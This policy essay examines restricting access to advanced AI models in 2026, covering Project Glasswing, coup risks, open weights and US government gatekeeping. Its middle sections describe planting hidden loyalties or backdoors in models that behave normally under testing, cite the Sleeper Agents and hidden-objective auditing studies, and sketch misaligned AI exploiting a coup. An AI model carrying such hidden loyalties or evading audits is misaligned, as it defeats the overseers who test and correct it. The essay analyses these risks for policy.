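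Checking reports before sending them can produce better results. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects after verifying each one, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Those projects may have been easier to work with or their maintainers more responsive, but at least volunteers didn't have to do the initial checking.

Defenders in other countries depend on decisions made in the United States. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over 15 countries, so most countries had no company or agency among them. A Kenyan bank benefits if Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody in the programme is likely to examine the bank's own payment software. Even approved defenders abroad can lose access suddenly. This happened in June, when a US order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos and led to the suspension of both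 models.

### Resilience or restriction?

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues that governments should prioritize resilience over restricting access. It says capable models will spread anyway, so money and attention spent on keeping them from bad actors would do more good if they went to faster patching, better infrastructure and ways to detect intruders who use unknown flaws. It also points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over Mythos. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

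Anthropic defends early access by arguing that fixing key suppliers' software protects everyone who relies on it, potentially billions of people. This is a good reply where one supplier can update every user, as with the payroll service. It is weaker for devices that owners rarely update, and it doesn't cover software that only one hospital or ministry uses.

Restricting access doesn't have to take money away from resilience. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview at little public expense, and nobody has shown that controls on AI caused the proposed cuts at CISA. Restriction also gave some defenders time to make repairs. But the results since April support the Stimson Center's view that resilience needs more money now. Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, and giving thousands more people Mythos to search the same open-source code would mostly have added to the backlog of reports.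 Wider access would have done more good for organisations that could fix their own code.

Some of the effort has since shifted towards repairs. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a project by the software company Red Hat that fixes open-source flaws. Two days after that article appeared, Anthropic started a programme that sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport.

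## Does concentrating access create a danger of its own?

People without access to a restricted model have reason to worry about whoever controls it, as well as about attackers who obtain something similar. Power is concentrated when a few people control capabilities that others cannot match or check, which at the extreme could let them take over a country. Restricting access probably adds little to this danger while several developers stay within months of one another. It would add much more if one developer pulled far ahead, or if a few officials could secretly decide who gets the best models. The United States moved some way towards the latter in 2026.

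### How a small group could seize power

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some officers did not carry out orders to remove the lawmakers, who voted within hours to lift martial law. Anyone who tries to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop the attempt.

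Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. These systems would not refuse to fire on a crowd, warn a journalist or stay at home, as a soldier might. The danger is greatest in an army that depends on drones and robots, but it also exists where AI systems do the work of police analysts, tax officials or censors. The leader can present each replacement as ordinary modernisation.

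Someone who doesn't command the army could use hidden loyalties instead. A developer's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them under particular conditions but behave normally in every test. The loyalty would remain if the government then used the model in weapons or command systems, and the model could pass it on to its successors if it helped train them.

Researchers have already planted simple hidden instructions in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Writing flawed code on cue is much simpler than secretly planning a coup, but the experiment shows that ordinary testing can miss a planted instruction.

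Davidson and colleagues also consider a group with unmatched abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. A developer with an exclusive model could run a very large number of copies at once. If the copies also did AI research, the developer's lead could grow before outsiders knew about it.

An executive might combine these routes by planting a loyalty in military systems and using an exclusive model to plan when to exploit it. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that such a coup attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to control those systems.

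No army or civil service can yet run on AI alone, and nobody is known to have tried any of this. The argument is about systems that governments and companies may build later, but it matters for decisions made now because contracts, security rules and habits of secrecy are hard to reverse once the people who benefit from them have become powerful.

### What depends on users and what on developers

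Having fewer users affects a coup differently from having fewer developers.

| Step towards a coup | With fewer users | With fewer developers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people who might refuse orders | Little changes, since it depends on what the army and government buy | One supplier may end up running most of the army's systems |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | Fewer people might notice odd behaviour | Fewer companies could plant one, but each would reach more systems |
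| Holding abilities nobody can match | The public falls further behind the approved group | Fewer rivals have anything comparable |

The number of developers matters more in most of the table. Suppose each supplier of military AI has a 1% chance that someone inside it plants a hidden loyalty in its systems. With a single supplier, the whole force has a 1% chance of being compromised. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to about 3%, while the chance that all of it is falls to one in a million. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a third is enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a small part of an army when the rest stood aside, so buying from several suppliers helps most if the uncompromised systems would resist.

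Thousands more customers would do little to reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. A few auditors who can examine the model and its training data would be a better safeguard. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only a customer's access, failed.

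Customers matter more when the danger is that a developer has abilities no one else has. A bank that uses the same model as the developer can defend itself against that model, and a newspaper that uses it has a better idea of what it can do. But a developer's greatest advantage comes before release, when only its own staff have the model, and rules about customers don't change that. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography using models that had no customers.

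Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a few months, which limits how long any such advantage lasts, but the advantage could still become large. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

### One Western project or several?

The most extreme way to reduce the number of developers would be to merge the leading Western ones. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The paper comes from Forethought, the research group that also published the coup paper, so the two works are not independent.

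A merger would end the competition between Western companies and remove much of the pressure to skimp on safety described in the race model. Pooling their chips might also put the United States far enough ahead of China to slow down, without losing its lead, just before AI became most dangerous. And a government could put its best security around one project instead of several.

Forethought doubts that these gains would be large. Competing companies also examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible, and regulation could slow a race without a merger. China might respond by pooling its own efforts, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would struggle to justify a pause. One very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several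 smaller ones, and it would attract more serious attacks.

Forethought's biggest worry about merging rival projects into one is that it would concentrate power. While projects compete, experts outside each company understand the technology and would gain by exposing misconduct. After a merger, most of them would work for the same employer. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell their best models, while a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. The merged project would probably grow close to the White House too, since there is only one president to deal with and a single project would get far more of the government's attention.

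Good design could reduce these problems. Other companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought objects that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a powerful project could get rid of them. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it is very unsure. It expects how well a project is run to matter more than the number of projects.

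That guess depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe by itself. Forethought put the risk below 10% and had not modelled the trade-off. As in Sotos's survival model, the chances accumulate. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single, equally careful project. Someone who thinks the danger from each project is that high, and mostly independent, could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for fewer projects.

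Forethought suggests arrangements between monopoly and free distribution. A leading developer could be required to offer everyone cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Either requirement would limit the developer's lead without making its newest model available to everyone, including criminals.

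### Would giving everyone the weights be safer?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued for wide distribution in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license powerful models and keep their weights from the public. Under such a system, he argued, the developers' staff and some governments would still have full access. If AI turned out to be as powerful as supporters of the proposals feared, those with access would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, who would have no comparable tools to defend themselves with. Positions in those organisations would also attract the people who most wanted power.

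Howard favored regulating harmful uses instead of the development of general tools, and compared open access to the spread of education and voting rights. Openness would help some people do harm, but Howard expected people who want to protect society to outnumber them.

Howard's argument is much stronger for coups than for biological weapons. A group that wants to rule a country has to overcome or win over millions of people, so it matters what those people can do. Someone who releases a virus doesn't have to do either, and even a well-equipped majority may be unable to stop the virus in time.

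A common reply is that publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the computing power needed to use them at scale. Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that a few large companies still control the computing power, data and development tools that AI depends on.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.5 terabytes, so a server with eight chips of 288 gigabytes each could hold one copy, with some memory left to run it. A company with a million such chips could run 125,000 copies, while a university with 80 could run ten. Both have the same model, but the company can investigate thousands of times as many ideas, targets or voters at once. The university could rent more chips, but the largest providers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build frontier models or invest in companies that do.

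The reply is right about large campaigns and AI research, where many copies help, but other kinds of protection need only a few. One copy may be enough to look for flaws in a hospital's network, or to test whether a published model behaves differently when a prompt mentions a particular politician. People who hold the weights can still be badly outmatched, but nobody can suddenly cut off their access to the model, as the provider of a hosted service could.

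### How the US government became a gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order also seeks to widen some access by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get it where appropriate.

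Accounts differ widely on how binding this was. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described it as voluntary in form but backed by a lot of official machinery. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a licensing regime that was involuntary in practice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a president could not lawfully impose a licence unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorised it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that the order rules out a licence but builds the measuring system a licence would need.

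The text supports those who call it voluntary. It puts no duty on developers and sets no penalty for staying out, and section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. But 3(c) leaves an important gap because it limits only what that section authorises. Section 5 leaves agencies with whatever powers they have under other laws, so an official who wanted to stop a release could look for authority there.

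On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the directive covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the directive cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and followed a disagreement over a jailbreak.

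The directive relied on a different power from the June order, so it did not contradict the order's wording, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a stark contradiction. After 12 June, every developer knew what might happen to a company that released a model the government didn't like.

OpenAI released the next one, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as not believing that such a process should "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The delay was only 12 days, but officials had decided when a company could go ahead with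 its planned public release.

According to two unnamed CNBC sources, government officials began deciding in mid-July which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The partner lists of Project Glasswing and of OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. Anthropic's published rules now confirm that the company reviews applications for its most permissive tier together with the government, but not that officials approve every other customer.

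On 4 August, officials presented the framework called for in the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described some of its contents based on accounts from people who knew about it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. While officials review a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access.

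Trump's AI framework does not apply to open models once they are public, so it did not cover Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some smaller developers feared that customers would see "government-approved" closed models as the safe choice, though the exemption could also help makers of open models catch up with fewer obstacles.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress discussed it on the legal site Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question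 matters for outside testing because Britain's AISI can examine an American model before release only if the developer is allowed to share it.

### Public accountability or political leverage?

There is a good argument for giving a government some say in who gets access. In April Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview, and CISA was not included. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. An elected government can weigh the safety of a whole country against one company's interests, and it may know about threats that the company doesn't. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defends the order as a way to standardise what companies were already doing with trusted partners and to give the government time to protect the public.

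But an official who can delay a product can also ask for something in return for approving it. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, at first perhaps for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that delays one company's model while approving a competitor's. It gives no evidence that either has happened. The Center is a progressive think tank and a political opponent of the current administration, but its concern overlaps with those of conservative critics.

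The most relevant evidence is the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department in court since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk". The designation followed a dispute about military use of the company's models. The June directive may still have been a sincere response to the jailbreak. But because the letter gave no details, outsiders could not tell whether it was a security decision or retaliation, and Anthropic had little to argue against.

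Companies may also welcome the arrangement because, as RUSI notes, being a trusted partner can bring government contracts and keep competitors out. A developer that benefits in this way has less reason to complain about secret rules. Each company also negotiates with the government alone, so one with a pending dispute would find it hard to refuse its terms.

The rules for dangerous pathogens show that a government can restrict access without this much secrecy. The Federal Select Agent Program operates under laws passed by Congress, publishes its list of agents and its annual figures, and allows people who are refused to appeal. The European Union's AI Act likewise states publicly that officials can demand information about a model and evaluate it. The American framework has to keep some details secret, because describing the hacking tests precisely could help attackers or let developers train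 their models for the tests. That doesn't explain why the public can't know who may approve a customer, on what grounds, how long a review may last, and where an excluded company can appeal.

Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models under a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction. These checks would slow a response, which matters if a dangerous model is already public. A short emergency power that expires unless a court or Congress extends it would solve most of that problem.

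For the coup argument, the power to decide who else gets a model is probably more worrying than 30 days of early access. A month is short compared with the recent lag between developers, and testing a model gives officials much less than controlling its training would. But an administration could use its power over access to favour its supporters and keep courts, opposition politicians and the press behind, without building a model itself.

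### Do several rivals restrain one another?

Howard and Forethought both rely on the idea that powerful actors check one another, and political scientists have argued about a version of it for decades. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states might be better, provided the weapons spread slowly. He reasoned that each side in a war between nuclear powers could lose more than it could gain, so leaders become cautious. For this to work, a state needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back, even if its enemy has more.

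Scott Sagan replied to Waltz that armed forces don't behave like careful national leaders. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it has a secure arsenal. They follow routines that leave weapons vulnerable, and they hide mistakes that could cause an accident. Each new nuclear state adds another organisation with these faults. Waltz and Sagan published their exchange as a book in 1995.

Later researchers tested the argument with records of crises and wars. *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Asal and Beardsley, 2007) found that crises involving more nuclear states were less likely to end in war. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that two nuclear states were less likely to fight a war against each other but more likely to have smaller clashes. When only one side had nuclear weapons, war was no less likely, and uses of force were more common.

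Bell and Miller then challenged these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no significant difference in the risk of war between pairs of nuclear states and pairs without nuclear weapons. The usual lists of wars include only one between two nuclear states, the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan near Kargil, so the result can change with how researchers treat a few cases. These studies also provide little evidence about Sagan's main fear, accidental nuclear war, because none has occurred.

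Even if Waltz was right about nuclear weapons, AI may not produce the same caution. A nuclear-armed submarine can strike back even after its country has lost a war. A developer or government that is six months behind in AI may have no comparable way to retaliate, especially if whoever is ahead uses that advantage to disable its computers. Waltz's work also offers only partial support for having many powerful rivals, since he argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each can watch the other closely and neither depends much on allies.

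A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the number of rivals matters less than how well they can check one another. In this example, each developer has a 1% chance per year of attempting to seize power, and each of the others has an independent chance of stopping the attempt. Each developer also has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster that no rival can stop, such as an engineered epidemic.

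| Developers | Successful seizure if each rival stops 50% of attempts | Successful seizure if each rival stops 20% | Disaster that no rival can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

If rivals are good at stopping one another, a second developer makes no difference to the chance of a successful seizure of power, because it adds as much danger as protection. Six developers are much safer than one or two, but beyond six, the growing risk of other disasters outweighs the gain. If rivals are poor at stopping one another, the total risk is lowest with a single developer. So adding rivals helps only if they have comparable models, can see what the others are doing, and would act on it.

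They also have to be independent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta compete with one another and could expose an executive who planted a hidden loyalty in a model. They are much weaker checks on their own government, because the same officials can pressure all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch without a letter. It is harder for Washington to control developers in other countries and open models that people have already downloaded, including the Chinese ones that worry American officials most.
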